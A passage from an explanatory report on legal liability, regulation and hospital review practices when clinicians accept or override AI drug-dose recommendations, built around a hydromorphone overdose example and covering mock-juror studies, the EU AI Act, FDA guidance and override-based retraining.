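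On 29 October 2026 the American Medical Association (AMA), the largest US doctors' organisation, published its own proposal, which would place responsibility on whoever is best placed to understand a tool's risks and prevent harm. Bruce (2026), in *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*, reports that the framework divides liability among physicians, developers and health systems and targets indemnification clauses, the contract terms by which a vendor passes its legal costs to the customer. The AMA represents physicians and has an interest in reducing what they pay. But its principle gives a sensible result in the hydromorphone case, because only the maker could have known that the program discarded the word "oral", while the prescriber could have known about the patient's kidneys.

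The EU is making it easier to claim against the maker. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to adopt a new product liability directive, which explicitly treats software as a product and applies to products that go on sale after that date. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused damage, but not that the maker was careless. If the maker doesn't obey a court order to disclose relevant evidence, the court can presume that the product was defective.

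### What a written reason can prove

Kusterbeck (2023), in *Did EP Decide Not to Follow Recommendation of Computer Decision Aid?*, asked two experts on decision support how documentation affects malpractice cases against emergency physicians. Dean Sittig said the record should show that the clinician saw the recommendation, thought about it and made a decision. If the clinician turns out to be wrong, the mistake then looks more like an error of judgement than carelessness. David Bates recommended writing down why the advice doesn't suit the particular patient. Both experts gave informed opinions but no data on verdicts.

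Sittig also noted that most alerts ignore the route of administration. An alert about a skin cream, for example, may warn of an interaction that occurs only with tablets. The hydromorphone error is therefore a known type, which makes it harder for a maker or hospital to call it unforeseeable.

A specific reason can be used against the person who wrote it. "Poor kidney function, takes no opioids now" supports an order for 0.2 mg, but if the same prescriber orders 2 mg for the same patient the next night, the note shows that they knew the risk. A collection of such notes shows that the hospital had notice, meaning that it knew of the danger and had the chance to act. A hospital that avoided collecting reasons to protect itself would still be making a mistake on legal grounds too, because without records it can't show that anyone was supervising the software.

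### How mock jurors judge doctors who disagree with AI

Courts have decided few cases about clinical AI, and Tacconelli and colleagues wrote in September 2026 that there were still too few real negligence cases to study. The AI rulings that attracted the most attention in 2025 concerned insurers. In *Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*, a federal judge in Minnesota let contract claims proceed over the insurer's alleged use of an algorithm to end coverage of nursing care, but dismissed most of the other claims. The closest precedent for a dosing tool may be *Lowe v. Cerner*, which concerned order-entry software that did not use AI. In 2022, a US appeals court revived a claim that the software's design had delayed a patient's oxygen monitoring after surgery.

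Researchers have therefore studied mock jurors. For *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) recruited about 2,000 US adults in March 2020. Each read one of four versions of a story about a woman with ovarian cancer. An AI system recommended either the standard chemotherapy dose, 900 mg every three weeks, or a nonstandard 4,500 mg. The physician either followed the advice or gave the other dose, and the patient was harmed in all four versions. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable physician could have made that decision, with a higher score meaning less risk of liability.

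Tacconelli and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024 with new US participants, German adults and German physicians, who stood in for court-appointed experts.

| What the physician did | US adults, 2020 | US adults, repeat | German adults | German physicians |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accepted standard advice | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Accepted nonstandard advice | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
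| Rejected nonstandard advice | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Rejected standard advice | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

Every group judged physicians less favourably for rejecting standard advice than for accepting it. Surprisingly, rejecting nonstandard advice did not protect physicians, even though they then gave the usual dose. In 2020, US participants even preferred physicians who accepted advice to give five times the standard dose over those who rejected it. In the repeat study, no group rated physicians significantly differently for accepting or rejecting nonstandard advice.

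The penalty for rejecting standard advice also shrank among US adults, from 1.90 points to 0.71. Attitudes to AI may have changed, but the size of the drop is uncertain because the two experiments used different recruitment companies and excluded about a third of people in 2020 and nearly half in the repeat for failing checks or not finishing.

A jury would probably judge a prescriber who accepts a recommendation for 2 mg of hydromorphone more harshly than these ratings suggest. The story participants read presented the higher chemotherapy dose as personalised advice from an approved system, and no expert testified against it. In a real trial, the patient's expert would show the jury the hydromorphone label and the kidney result. Participants also rated the decision individually instead of discussing it as a jury would.

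Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes experiments in which Michael Bernstein and colleagues asked more than 1,300 people to judge lawsuits against radiologists who had missed an abnormality. When the account of a missed brain bleed didn't mention AI, just over 56% sided with the patient. The share was 50% when the AI had also missed the bleed and nearly 75% when the AI had found it. In the case where both missed it, telling participants how often the AI wrongly cleared scans lowered the share from 50% to about a third. Measuring its software's error rate could therefore help a hospital defend its staff in court.

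The same team then tested whether the radiologist's workflow affects jurors' verdicts. *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, published in *Nature Health* in March 2026, describes an experiment with 282 mock jurors. In the case they judged, the AI correctly flagged a brain bleed and the radiologist still missed it. When the radiologist had read the scan only once, after seeing the AI's result, 106 of 142 jurors (74.7%) sided with the patient, compared with 74 of 140 (52.9%) when the radiologist had also read it beforehand without AI.

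This gives a pharmacist or prescriber a legal reason to write down a dose before looking at the recommendation. But the radiologist in the story made the same mistake with the same result in both versions, so jurors were responding to a procedure that didn't help the patient. A hospital could get the legal benefit from a first estimate that staff enter without thinking, and a lawyer for the patient would be right to ask how long the estimate took. The experiment can't separate the effect of reading the scan twice from the effect of reading it before seeing the AI's answer.

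### Why overriding can still be the safer choice

Baird, one of the radiology researchers, says in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* that such judgements push radiologists not to disagree with AI, because anyone who disagrees and is wrong will have it used against them. A prescriber might draw the same lesson. But all these experiments start after the patient has come to harm, and Tobia and colleagues point out that the risk of liability has two parts:

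risk of liability = chance of harm × chance of being found liable if harm occurs

Suppose following the 2 mg recommendation has a 5% chance of causing serious harm, and jurors would blame the prescriber in half of those cases. The prescriber's risk of being blamed for serious harm is 2.5%. If ordering 0.2 mg instead has a 0.1% chance of causing serious harm, and jurors would blame the prescriber for rejecting the AI's advice in 75% of those cases, the risk is 0.075%, about one thirty-third as much. The harm figures are invented, but jurors' added blame for overriding would have to be enormous to outweigh a large difference in danger to the patient. It matters more when the two doses are about equally safe, but the prescriber then has less reason to override.

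The bigger danger is that a frightened prescriber won't do this calculation. Surveys cited in *From Assistance to Autonomy* found that the public mostly blames physicians for harm in AI-assisted care, while physicians more often blame developers and institutions. If physicians expect the software maker to share the blame, they may accept the AI's advice more readily than their legal liability justifies.

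### What the EU AI Act will require

The EU's AI Act will require that people be able to override high-risk AI systems. AI that is a medical device, or a safety component of one, counts as high-risk if an outside body must assess the device before sale. Software that recommends drug doses will usually need this assessment.

| Duty | Who has it | Meaning for a dosing tool |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Human oversight (Article 14) | Maker, with measures for the hospital to carry out | Staff can understand the tool's limits, stay alert to automation bias, and disregard, override or reverse its output |
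| Competent overseers (Article 26) | Hospital | The people overseeing the tool have the training, support and authority to do so |
| Automatic logs (Article 12) | Maker | The tool records events that help to identify risks and monitor its use |
| Keeping logs (Articles 19 and 26) | Maker and hospital, for logs each controls | At least six months, unless other law says otherwise |

"Authority" is probably the most useful word in that list for staff. A ward that tells nurses they may override a recommendation but disciplines those who do would have trouble claiming that they had authority. The Act doesn't require a written reason for each override.

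A hospital that deletes its logs after six months could lose evidence before it learns of a legal claim. Patients in England generally have three years from the injury, or from when they learned of it, to start a case, and many US states allow two. German law requires doctors to keep treatment records for ten years, so in Germany, copying the AI's recommendation and the clinician's response into the patient's record would preserve both for that long.

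None of these duties applies to a dosing tool yet. In July 2026 the EU amended the Act to postpone them. National Law Review (2026) gives the new date for stand-alone high-risk systems, which include software for triaging emergency patients, as 2 December 2027. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reports a 12-month delay for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, which moves their date from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Until then, the EU's existing rules on medical devices and data protection apply, and a hospital that wants logs and a working override needs to require them in its contract.

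### The FDA's test of independent review

US law approaches the question from the other side, by asking which software escapes regulation as a medical device. The FDA explains its reading of that law in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), a guidance document from January 2026. Software for health professionals is exempt if it meets four criteria:

1. It doesn't analyse medical images or signals, such as a heart tracing.
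2. It works with medical information, such as diagnoses, single test results or guidelines.
3. It supports or recommends without replacing or directing the professional's judgement.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis of the recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

The hydromorphone software meets the first two criteria, since it reads a medication list and laboratory results. The third is doubtful because it proposes one specific dose. FDA treats a specific treatment directive as failing this criterion, though the agency doesn't intend to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. A maker could struggle to argue that 2 mg was the only clinically appropriate dose of a drug whose label gives a range.

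For the fourth criterion, the FDA recommends that makers identify the inputs, describe how they developed and tested the software, and show missing or unexpected data for the individual patient. A screen showing only "2 mg" would fall short, and adding "tablet, by mouth, stopped 14 months ago; no kidney result received" would bring it much closer to meeting these recommendations.

Software for urgent decisions automatically fails the fourth criterion, because the professional is unlikely to have time for a review. The FDA also cites automation bias, which it says increases under time pressure. Its examples of regulated devices include software that raises an alarm for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. But Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the agency still hasn't defined "time-critical", so a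 first opioid dose for severe pain might or might not count.

Software that fails the test is subject to the device rules, but failing doesn't make it illegal or unsafe. The guidance isn't binding. The test concerns what the maker enables the clinician to do, so a tool can pass even if no clinician at a particular hospital ever opens the page that explains its advice. In court, however, that page could count against a prescriber who was one click away from reading it.

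### What professional regulators expect

The Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the bodies that license US doctors, issued guidance on AI in 2024. Under this guidance, physicians are responsible for their decisions whether or not they follow the software. A physician who follows a recommendation should be ready to explain why, and simply carrying it out may fall below the standard of care even if the patient does well. A physician who departs from a recommendation should document the reason.

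The federation expects physicians to have a reason whether they follow or override AI advice, but asks them to write it down only when they override. Like an override log, this leaves no record of why a physician accepted a recommendation. A physician who accepted the recommended 2 mg dose would have to reconstruct the rationale months later, and for high-risk drugs, a reason written at the time is better evidence.

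British regulators take a similar position through general duties. The General Medical Council expects doctors' notes to include the decisions made and who made them. The Nursing and Midwifery Council's code requires nurses to record problems and what they did about them, so that colleagues have the information they need. The General Pharmaceutical Council expects pharmacists to use their professional judgement and speak up about concerns. A pharmacist who stops the 2 mg dose and records the kidney result meets these expectations, whether or not AI was involved.

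The American Nurses Association is a professional body with no regulatory power, but nurses' employers pay attention to it. A group it convened on AI in April 2026 concluded that AI must never substitute for a nurse's clinical reasoning and ethical responsibility, according to HIT Consultant (2026). This standard is hard to meet when an alert gives no explanation. Patricia Ball Dunlap, a nursing researcher at the University of Minnesota, points out that nurses who can't tell why an algorithm recommended something may find it harder to advocate for the patient.

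### Whether staff can refuse in practice

Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* describes how Adam Hart, an emergency nurse in Nevada, objected to a sepsis protocol. An AI alert flagged an elderly woman with dangerously low blood pressure, and the charge nurse told Hart to start intravenous fluids. Hart saw a dialysis catheter and warned that her kidneys couldn't cope with the fluid, which could end up in her lungs. The charge nurse told Hart to give it anyway because of the alert, but Hart refused. A physician who overheard them ordered dopamine, which raised the woman's blood pressure without adding fluid.

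This is Hart's account, and the hospital declined to discuss the case. Nobody can know what the fluids would have done. But the case shows how a prediction can turn into an order that no prescriber has thought about. The alert concerned the woman's risk of sepsis, the protocol specified the treatment, and the charge nurse pressed for it to be given. If no physician had been nearby and the woman had died of sepsis, a bare record would have shown an alert, an instruction and a nurse who didn't comply.

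Hospitals have good reasons to require a response to alerts. Sepsis kills quickly, and its early signs are easy to miss. In *Brad Goettl wants bedside nurses to help decide how hospitals use AI* (Hagland, 2026), Goettl, chief nursing officer of the American Nurses Enterprise, describes a patient whose heart rate rises over six hours from 87 to 92, 107 and then 125. An ordinary alarm sounds at 125, whereas a model can combine the earlier rise with a borderline fever and a previous wound infection. A fixed rule also protects patients when a nurse is overconfident or too busy, and it protects the hospital from having to explain why nobody acted.

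These reasons support a duty to look at the patient, but not a duty to give a drug. Elven Mitchell, an intensive care nurse at a Kaiser Permanente hospital in California, told *Scientific American* that policy there requires bedside staff to evaluate every alert from a central monitoring team, and that about half are false. If Mitchell's estimate is right, about half the alerts are real, compared with one in eleven in the earlier calculation for a rare error, so the policy is defensible, although it takes nurses away from other sick patients. Kaiser says that decisions remain with the care team.

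The main US quality measure for sepsis calls for a set volume of fluid for patients with very low blood pressure, but a clinician can order less and document a reason, such as kidney failure. A hospital could build similar exceptions into its protocols. The nurse would have to respond to the alert within minutes, but could hold the fluid or drug while a prescriber decided.

Staff also need to know who takes responsibility. Wells and Park (2026), in *AI Comes for Nursing*, a report for the AI Now Institute, argue that hospitals often expect nurses to use untested tools with no guidance on who is responsible when a tool makes an error. They cite a union's survey and the *Scientific American* article for this claim, so their report doesn't independently confirm the nurses' accounts in that article. The institute is also a critic of the AI industry. However, a manager can easily check whether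 a ward has this gap by asking its nurses whom they would call about a recommendation they thought was dangerous.

Few legal protections mention AI, but some general ones apply. In Texas, a nurse who believes in good faith that an assignment would breach their duty to a patient can ask for a review by other nurses, and the law bars retaliation for asking. Texas law also protects nurses who refuse to do something for which they could lose their licence. Many US states protect staff who report dangers to patients, but reporting a danger afterwards is different from refusing to act during the shift.

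Union contracts can give nurses a say before a hospital adopts a tool. At UC Davis Health in California, the nurses' contract let their representative, Melissa Beebe, demand a formal discussion before the hospital introduced BioButton, a sensor that tracks vital signs. Beebe says managers had few clear answers about how fast nurses had to respond to its alerts. The hospital dropped the device after about a year because the alerts offered no clear advantage over existing monitoring. The contract gave nurses a right to discuss the tool, which is weaker than a right to override it. A clause barring discipline for good-faith overrides with a recorded reason would better protect a nurse in Hart's position.

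### How a record can isolate one person

The case of RaDonda Vaught, which did not involve AI, shows what can happen when the evidence against an individual is much more detailed than the evidence about the system. In December 2017 Vaught, a nurse at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee, gave a 75-year-old patient vecuronium instead of the sedative Versed after the cabinet override described earlier, and the patient died.

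Prosecutors could follow Vaught's actions almost step by step. The cabinet log recorded the search, the override and the drug. The vial carried a warning that it contained a paralysing agent, and Vaught had to dissolve the powder inside, although Versed comes as a liquid. Vaught didn't stay to monitor the patient. In March 2022 a jury convicted Vaught of criminally negligent homicide and gross neglect of an impaired adult, and the judge imposed three years' probation. Tennessee's nursing board had already revoked Vaught's licence.

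That log showed less of the hospital's part in the error. The imaging area where Vaught gave the drug had no barcode scanner. Vaught told the nursing board that nurses used the override every day, even for bags of fluid, because of problems with the cabinets. The hospital didn't report the fatal error to the state as the law required, and it left the drug out of its account to the medical examiner. It settled with the family but faced no criminal charges. At the trial, a state investigator acknowledged hearing from a health department lawyer that the hospital bore a heavy burden of responsibility.

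Vaught's mistakes were still serious. But to judge whether a logged override was reckless, the jury needed to know whether overrides were rare or every nurse on the unit made several a shift. Similarly, if a prescriber accepts an AI-recommended dose of 2 mg within four seconds, investigators should find out how quickly colleagues accept such doses, how many recommendations they handle in an hour, and whether the hospital ever objected.

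Vaught reported the error promptly and answered investigators' questions openly, and prosecutors used her answers against her. Nurses' organisations warned that the conviction would discourage others from reporting mistakes. In 2024 Kentucky passed a law that shields health workers from criminal charges over medical errors, except for gross negligence and wanton or intentional misconduct. Such a law might not have helped Vaught, since prosecutors can argue that a fatal override was grossly negligent.

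### Confidential reviews and the patient's right to know

Hospitals want to discuss errors without producing evidence for a lawsuit. A 2005 US law lets them send safety information to a patient safety organisation, an outside body that analyses errors, and keeps that analysis confidential and mostly out of court. This protection matters because a pharmacist who admits to having trusted the software's rationale gives the hospital a reason to change the screen. If that admission can end the pharmacist's career, the hospital will probably never hear it, and the screen will stay the same for later patients.

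Patients have a strong case for disclosure. Someone sedated with an opioid can't know what the software recommended, who questioned it or how often the same thing had happened before. They need those facts to decide on further treatment and to seek compensation. Confidentiality can also protect an institution more than its staff. The public learned how Vaught's patient had died only after an anonymous tip brought federal inspectors to the hospital in 2018. The argument is stronger with AI because hundreds of hospitals may be using the same faulty version, and their patients would also want to know.

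Disclosing errors may cost hospitals less than they fear. The University of Michigan's health system began disclosing errors and offering compensation in 2001. Kachalia and colleagues reported in 2010 that new claims fell from 7.03 to 4.52 per 100,000 patient encounters, and lawsuits from 2.13 to 0.75. The study had no comparison group, and claims may also have been falling elsewhere in Michigan, but it found no sign that disclosure led to a surge in lawsuits.

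The two aims conflict less if hospitals separate facts from analysis. The US confidentiality law doesn't cover the medical record or other original documents, so a hospital can't hide the 2 mg recommendation by sending a copy to a safety organisation. English law requires hospitals to tell patients about serious harm, and restricts disclosure of what staff tell the national body that investigates safety incidents. Florida's constitution goes further towards openness by giving patients access to records of adverse incidents. In 2017 the state's supreme court ruled that a hospital couldn't use the federal confidentiality law to withhold reports that the state required.

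The patient should be able to obtain records of the hydromorphone dose recommendation, its inputs, the responses and the times, while the pharmacist's frank account of why the dose looked plausible belongs in the confidential review. It is harder to decide where earlier overrides for the same fault belong, because they come from other patients' records and hospitals usually compile them for safety work. If the count exists only inside a protected review, this patient's family may never learn that the hospital had twelve warnings. A hospital can avoid that by counting overrides as part of routine operations and giving the family the number without the other patients' names.

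## Learning from overrides and testing the checks

A hospital's override rate, the share of recommendations that clinicians changed or rejected, is easy to calculate but hard to interpret. Clinicians may override often because the advice is bad, because good advice appears at the wrong moment, or because they reject advice they should take. If they rarely override, the advice may be good, or they may be accepting whatever is on the screen.

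Bad timing can account for many overrides. In *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert*, clinicians overrode an alert about treating high blood pressure in patients with chronic kidney disease 59.6% of the time, and their comments pointed to interrupted work and to alerts that reached the wrong person. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes an alert that prompted physicians to verify a new patient's home medicines. It appeared when they opened the list before the pharmacists had finished their part, so overrides of it can't be used to assess clinical judgement.

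### Two hospitals with the same override rate

To interpret an override, a reviewer has to know whether the advice was right.

| | Clinician follows the advice | Clinician overrides the advice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Advice is right | Patient gets suitable treatment | Patient may miss treatment they need |
| Advice is wrong | Error goes on to the next check | Clinician stops the error |

Suppose two hospitals use the same software, which makes 1,000 recommendations at each, 100 of them wrong. Clinicians at both hospitals override 200.

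| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Right advice followed | 790 | 720 |
| Right advice overridden | 110 | 180 |
| Wrong advice overridden | 90 | 20 |
| Wrong advice followed | 10 | 80 |
| Override rate | 20% | 20% |

Clinicians at Hospital B miss eight times as many wrong recommendations as those at Hospital A. A review of the overrides would reveal a problem, because 45% of the overrides at Hospital A stopped wrong advice, compared with 10% at Hospital B.

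But reviewing only overrides can also mislead. Suppose Hospital C has worse software that makes 200 wrong recommendations in 1,000. Its clinicians override 90 of the wrong ones and 110 right ones. Its overrides look the same as Hospital A's, but its clinicians follow 110 wrong recommendations, compared with 10 at Hospital A. Hospital C can discover this only by reviewing recommendations that clinicians accepted.

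Reviewers also need to judge the recommendation and the final order separately, because a prescriber can reject a recommended 2 mg of hydromorphone and still end up ordering an unsafe 0.65 mg.

### Reviewing a sample of decisions

A review could go as follows.

1. The safety team draws a random sample of overrides and another of acceptances. It can add suspicious cases, such as doses accepted within seconds, but should count them separately because they would distort the error rate.
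2. Someone who won't judge the cases removes the outcome and everything else that staff recorded after the decision.
3. Two reviewers separately read the chart as it stood at the time and write down a range of acceptable doses.
4. The reviewers then see the recommendation and the final order, and judge each against their range. A third person settles disagreements.
5. The team traces each wrong recommendation, and each wrong response to one, back to its cause.
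6. Whoever owns the faulty part fixes it, and the team tests the fix on the original case.
7. The team tells the staff who reported the problem what it found and changed.

Hiding outcomes from reviewers matters because people judge the same decision more harshly when they know it ended badly. A reviewer who sees that the patient was given naloxone will probably call a 0.4 mg opioid dose reckless, and one who sees that the patient was comfortable may let a 2 mg dose pass. The team can look at outcomes after the reviewers have given their judgements.

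In the earlier example of 5,000 high-risk recommendations a year, clinicians overrode 500 and accepted 4,500. If 1% of the acceptances were wrong, a random sample of 100 acceptances would have a 63% chance of including at least one wrong one, and a sample of 300 would have a 95% chance. If two reviewers each spent ten minutes on every case, 300 cases would take 100 hours of their combined time. That is a lot for a small hospital, which could start by reviewing only opioid and insulin cases.

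The team usually has to find out both why the recommendation was wrong and why the clinician responded as they did. In the hydromorphone case, the prescriber may have accepted the dose because the kidney result was on a different screen. Reminding prescribers to be careful would not fix the screen layout or the missing route.

### What reviewers found when they judged overrides

Most of the research concerns conventional drug alerts. At one 793-bed teaching hospital, clinicians overrode 73.3% of allergy, drug-interaction and duplicate-drug alerts over three years. About 60% of the overrides were appropriate. If those figures hold across all the alerts, about 44 of every 100 alerts ended in an appropriate override and 29 in an inappropriate one. A manager who saw only the override rate could wrongly put all the blame on the staff or all of it on the software.

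Other hospitals have had very different results. Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed 23 studies. Depending on the study, clinicians overrode 46.2% to 96.2% of alerts, and reviewers considered 29.4% to 100% of the overrides appropriate. Reviewers within a study mostly agreed, with a kappa of 0.79 to 0.97 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect). The spread therefore probably comes more from differences in the alerts, hospitals and criteria than from inconsistent reviewers, although reviewers can agree and still be wrong.

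The low figure of 29.4% also appears in a study directly relevant to the 78-year-old's case. *Understanding physicians’ behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients* reports that prescribers overrode 3,221 of 4,120 kidney-related drug alerts (78.2%). Reviewers examined 289 of the overrides and considered only 85 (29.4%) appropriate. In most of those 85, the patient's kidney function had dropped only temporarily or was fluctuating around the drug's cut-off, so a reviewer who saw only the latest kidney result would have misjudged the override.

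The same study gives a reason not to rank staff by how often they override. The 25 most frequent overriders dismissed 95.0% of their alerts, compared with 78.9% for the rest of the group, but their overrides were only slightly less appropriate.

### Complaints as a way to find faults

A serious software fault can affect thousands of patients in a day, and staff who see it can report it much sooner than reviewing a sample would reveal it. *Real-Time User Feedback to Support Clinical Decision Support System Improvement* (Rubins, McCoy and colleagues, 2022) describes how Mass General Brigham in Boston and Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville collected such reports. Staff could click a smiling, neutral or frowning face on any alert and add a comment, or type a comment while overriding the alert.

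The paper reports about 47.5 million alerts over what it calls a 30-month period, although its stated dates span 41 months. Staff left 623,270 override comments but only 2,639 comments through the face icons. The icon comments were more useful on average, because people who clicked a feedback link meant to give feedback, while many override comments just documented something about the patient. A frown without a comment didn't help, because nobody could tell what had annoyed the user.

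Rubins and colleagues give four examples of faults that staff exposed.

| Alert | Cause of the complaints | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Antidepressants that interact with anaesthetics | A test setting went live, so the alert appeared for every adult | Fixed within 4 hours, after 2,042 patient encounters |
| Missing beta blocker before heart surgery | The software's list of beta blockers omitted carvedilol | Alerts fell by 97% |
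| Possible sepsis | The alert didn't show why it had appeared | New text gave the reasons, and the number of alerts stayed the same |
| Patient has no primary team | A small hospital didn't assign such teams | That hospital switched the alert off |

In the first case, complaints reached the team much faster than the report sent through the ordinary IT help desk. The team also tries to answer everyone who leaves feedback, and staff are often grateful and mention other problems. At two Saudi hospitals, by contrast, clinicians typed a reason for fewer than 0.5% of overrides, and 68% of those entries were meaningless characters such as "CCCC", according to *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts*. The hospitals differ in many ways, but staff have little reason to write a careful comment if they never hear back.

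The Boston team spends about an hour each working day reading override comments, plus up to half an hour on charts. It received at least 450 comments per working day, so an hour allows about eight seconds for each. In *Why do users override alerts?*, Liu, McCoy and colleagues (2024) used a language model to summarise override comments, which could help a smaller team.

Angry override comments are a good place to start looking for faulty alert rules. In *Cranky comments*, Aaron, McEvoy and colleagues studied the 120 alert rules at a Boston health system that had attracted at least ten override comments. After checking the comments against charts and the rules' logic, they classed 62 rules as broken and 13 as improvable. Those 75 rules made up 27% of all the rules that had fired. One faulty firing was enough to class a rule as broken, so some of the faults may have been minor. They did not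 examine the 162 rules with fewer comments, which may also have had faults.

The researchers then tested whether a computer could find the faulty rules from the comments alone. Ranking the rules by how often they received comments put 8 faulty rules in the top 20, fewer than the average of about 12 expected from a random ranking. Ranking them by the share of comments containing words or punctuation that suggested frustration put 16 there. A trained classifier found 17, but it took much more work to set up.

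One of the improvable rules had nearly the same flaw as the hydromorphone software. It reminded clinicians to measure blood levels of cyclosporine, a drug that suppresses the immune system, and the comments included "NOT ON CYCLOSPORINE" followed by 26 exclamation marks. The rule didn't check how the drug was given, so it included patients who were only using cyclosporine eye drops.

These programmes can miss faults that users don't notice, which matters more for doses recommended by AI. The Boston and Nashville study left out drug warnings and predictive models, and the faults it found were mostly obvious to the people who complained. A prescriber who finds 2 mg of hydromorphone plausible has no reason to complain, so a hospital still needs to review the recommendations that prescribers accept.

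Clinicians can also wrongly assume that colleagues will read what they type in a comment box. In Boston, some clinicians typed "implant is MRI compatible" into an alert, apparently expecting the MRI staff to see it, but the comment never reached them. A prescriber who types "check breathing every 15 minutes" into an override box could make the same mistake, so the box should show who will read the comment.

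### Using overrides to retrain the software

A vendor could also let the software learn from overrides automatically. *Learning from Disagreement* (Singh, Gupta and colleagues, April 2026) proposes treating each override as training data, much as developers train language models on people's preferences between two answers. A clinician who changes a recommendation supplies such a preference and also shows what would have been better. The authors work for Altitude and developed the idea from a system already in use for chronic disease.

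They divide overrides into five types, because each type should change a different part of the system.

| Type | Why the clinician overrides | What the override should update |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Context | Knows something about the patient that the software doesn't | The patient information the software uses |
| Judgement | Has the same information but disagrees | The model's ranking of treatments |
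| Workflow | Agrees but lacks the time, staff or tools | Nothing, so it stays out of the training data |
| Protocol | Has to follow a local rule | The software's information about local rules |
| Capability | Lacks the skill or confidence to carry out the advice | The estimate of the clinician's skill, and perhaps the help on offer |

Clinicians don't label their overrides this way, so another program has to infer the type from the order, the clinician's past behaviour and any recorded reason. Leaving workflow overrides out of the training data may be sensible, but a hospital should still count them. Managers need to know, for example, if nurses keep rejecting close monitoring because the ward is short-staffed.

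The proposal also gives more weight to overrides by more capable clinicians:

weight = *b*₀ + *b*₁ × capability

Capability is scored from 0 to 1 and can differ by field, so a clinician may score high for heart failure and low for kidney disease. The constant *b*₀ gives everyone some influence, and *b*₁ sets how much more capability adds.

Singh and colleagues give the example of SGLT2 inhibitors, drugs that reduce hospital admissions for heart failure. When the software correctly recommends starting one, experienced internists might override the advice 15% of the time, mid-career nurse practitioners 55% and early-career nurse practitioners 80%, because many of the nurse practitioners have never started a patient on the drug and prefer to refer the patient to a cardiologist. Software that gives every clinician's overrides equal weight would rate the recommendation as poor and stop making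 it. Singh and colleagues call this suppression bias.

The effect of weighting depends on the numbers chosen. This example uses invented group sizes and weights, and the software drops any recommendation with a combined override rate above 50%.

| Group | Clinicians | Override rate | Steep weights | Mild weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Experienced internists | 10 | 15% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Mid-career nurse practitioners | 20 | 55% | 0.6 | 0.8 |
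| Early-career nurse practitioners | 20 | 80% | 0.3 | 0.65 |
| Combined override rate | 50 | 57% | 46% | 53% |

The software keeps the recommendation when the weights strongly favor the experts, but drops it when the weights are equal or favor the experts only slightly. Whoever sets the weights therefore partly decides which treatments patients are offered.

The method of scoring capability is harder to defend. A new system would start from credentials, specialty and years of experience, then raise a clinician's score when the current model predicts their choices well and lower it when the model doesn't. Suppose the model wrongly favours 2 mg of hydromorphone and most prescribers accept it. A pharmacist who correctly keeps rejecting that dose will look unpredictable, get a low score and lose influence over the model. An experienced nurse such as Adam Hart, who refused to give fluids to a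 dialysis patient, could start with a low score because of his credential alone.

Singh and colleagues recognise this circularity. They propose comparing the trained model with patients' outcomes and rejecting it if its preferred actions are associated with worse results. That could work for blood pressure, which clinicians measure often, but it would be much slower for a rare event such as an opioid stopping someone's breathing. Sicker patients may also do worse whatever the clinician decides, and the paper acknowledges that separating the effects of illness from those of the decision takes specialised statistical methods.

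Supervisors would also see the scores on a display. If disagreeing with the software can lower a score that a manager sees, staff have a reason to accept doubtful advice. A hospital considering such a system should have its own senior clinicians set the scores for high-risk drugs, and let staff see and challenge their own scores.

The paper warns that weighting can amplify a bias the experts share, and that clinicians who accept nearly every recommendation will seem to endorse the software until outcome data show otherwise. It also warns that the system could learn to treat minority patients differently without a clinical reason, and that it has no safeguard against this yet.

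The paper's most troubling warning is that the software can't correct a recommendation it no longer shows. If it stops recommending cardiology referrals, nobody can accept or override one, and patients who needed a referral get worse. Override rates would be low, so the model would appear to be working well. The paper recommends occasionally bringing back low-ranked recommendations on test cases, comparing the software with guidelines, and monitoring what it has stopped recommending.

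The paper reports no validation of its framework, though it says tests are under way. Its figures of 15%, 55% and 80% are illustrations. It also argues that the framework suits chronic disease, where the same clinicians make similar decisions for months, better than one-off decisions in acute care. An opioid injection is a one-off acute decision. For now, it would be safer for the hydromorphone team to let a case change the software only after a person has reviewed it and confirmed what was wrong than to let every override do so.

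### Testing whether the checks catch errors

Override records show what clinicians did with advice, but not how many errors a second checker missed. The American Medical Informatics Association (AMIA) makes a similar point in a diagram on human oversight, where it warns that a human "check" isn't enough and recommends monitoring users' behaviour along with the AI. A hospital can test its checkers in three ways.

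Direct observation shows whether staff follow the procedure, as it did for the primed checks in Sydney, but it is a poor way to measure how well checks detect errors. If one dose in 100 is wrong, an observer who watches 200 checks will see about two errors. People may also check more carefully when watched, and an observer who notices a dangerous dose has to step in, which ends the test.

Timestamps can cover every order with little extra work. A hospital can use them to measure the gap between two signatures and how long a recommendation was on screen before the prescriber accepted it. If half the acceptances take less than three seconds, those prescribers can't have read the source entry in that time, though they may have looked at the chart earlier. A steady fall in acceptance times over several months could mean that staff are getting faster with practice or have stopped looking, so it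 is a reason to examine some of the quickest cases.

The record can also help test whether pharmacists estimate doses before they see the AI's figure. Independent estimates should vary, as the London doctors' doses did. If pharmacists' estimates match the software's dose exactly in 95% of cases but match each other's in only 40%, the pharmacists are probably seeing the recommendation first.

Seeded errors are the most direct test, because the tester knows how many there were. They belong in a simulation or a test copy of the record system. An error planted in a real patient's order could reach the patient if everyone missed it. A useful test for AI-recommended doses would have these features:

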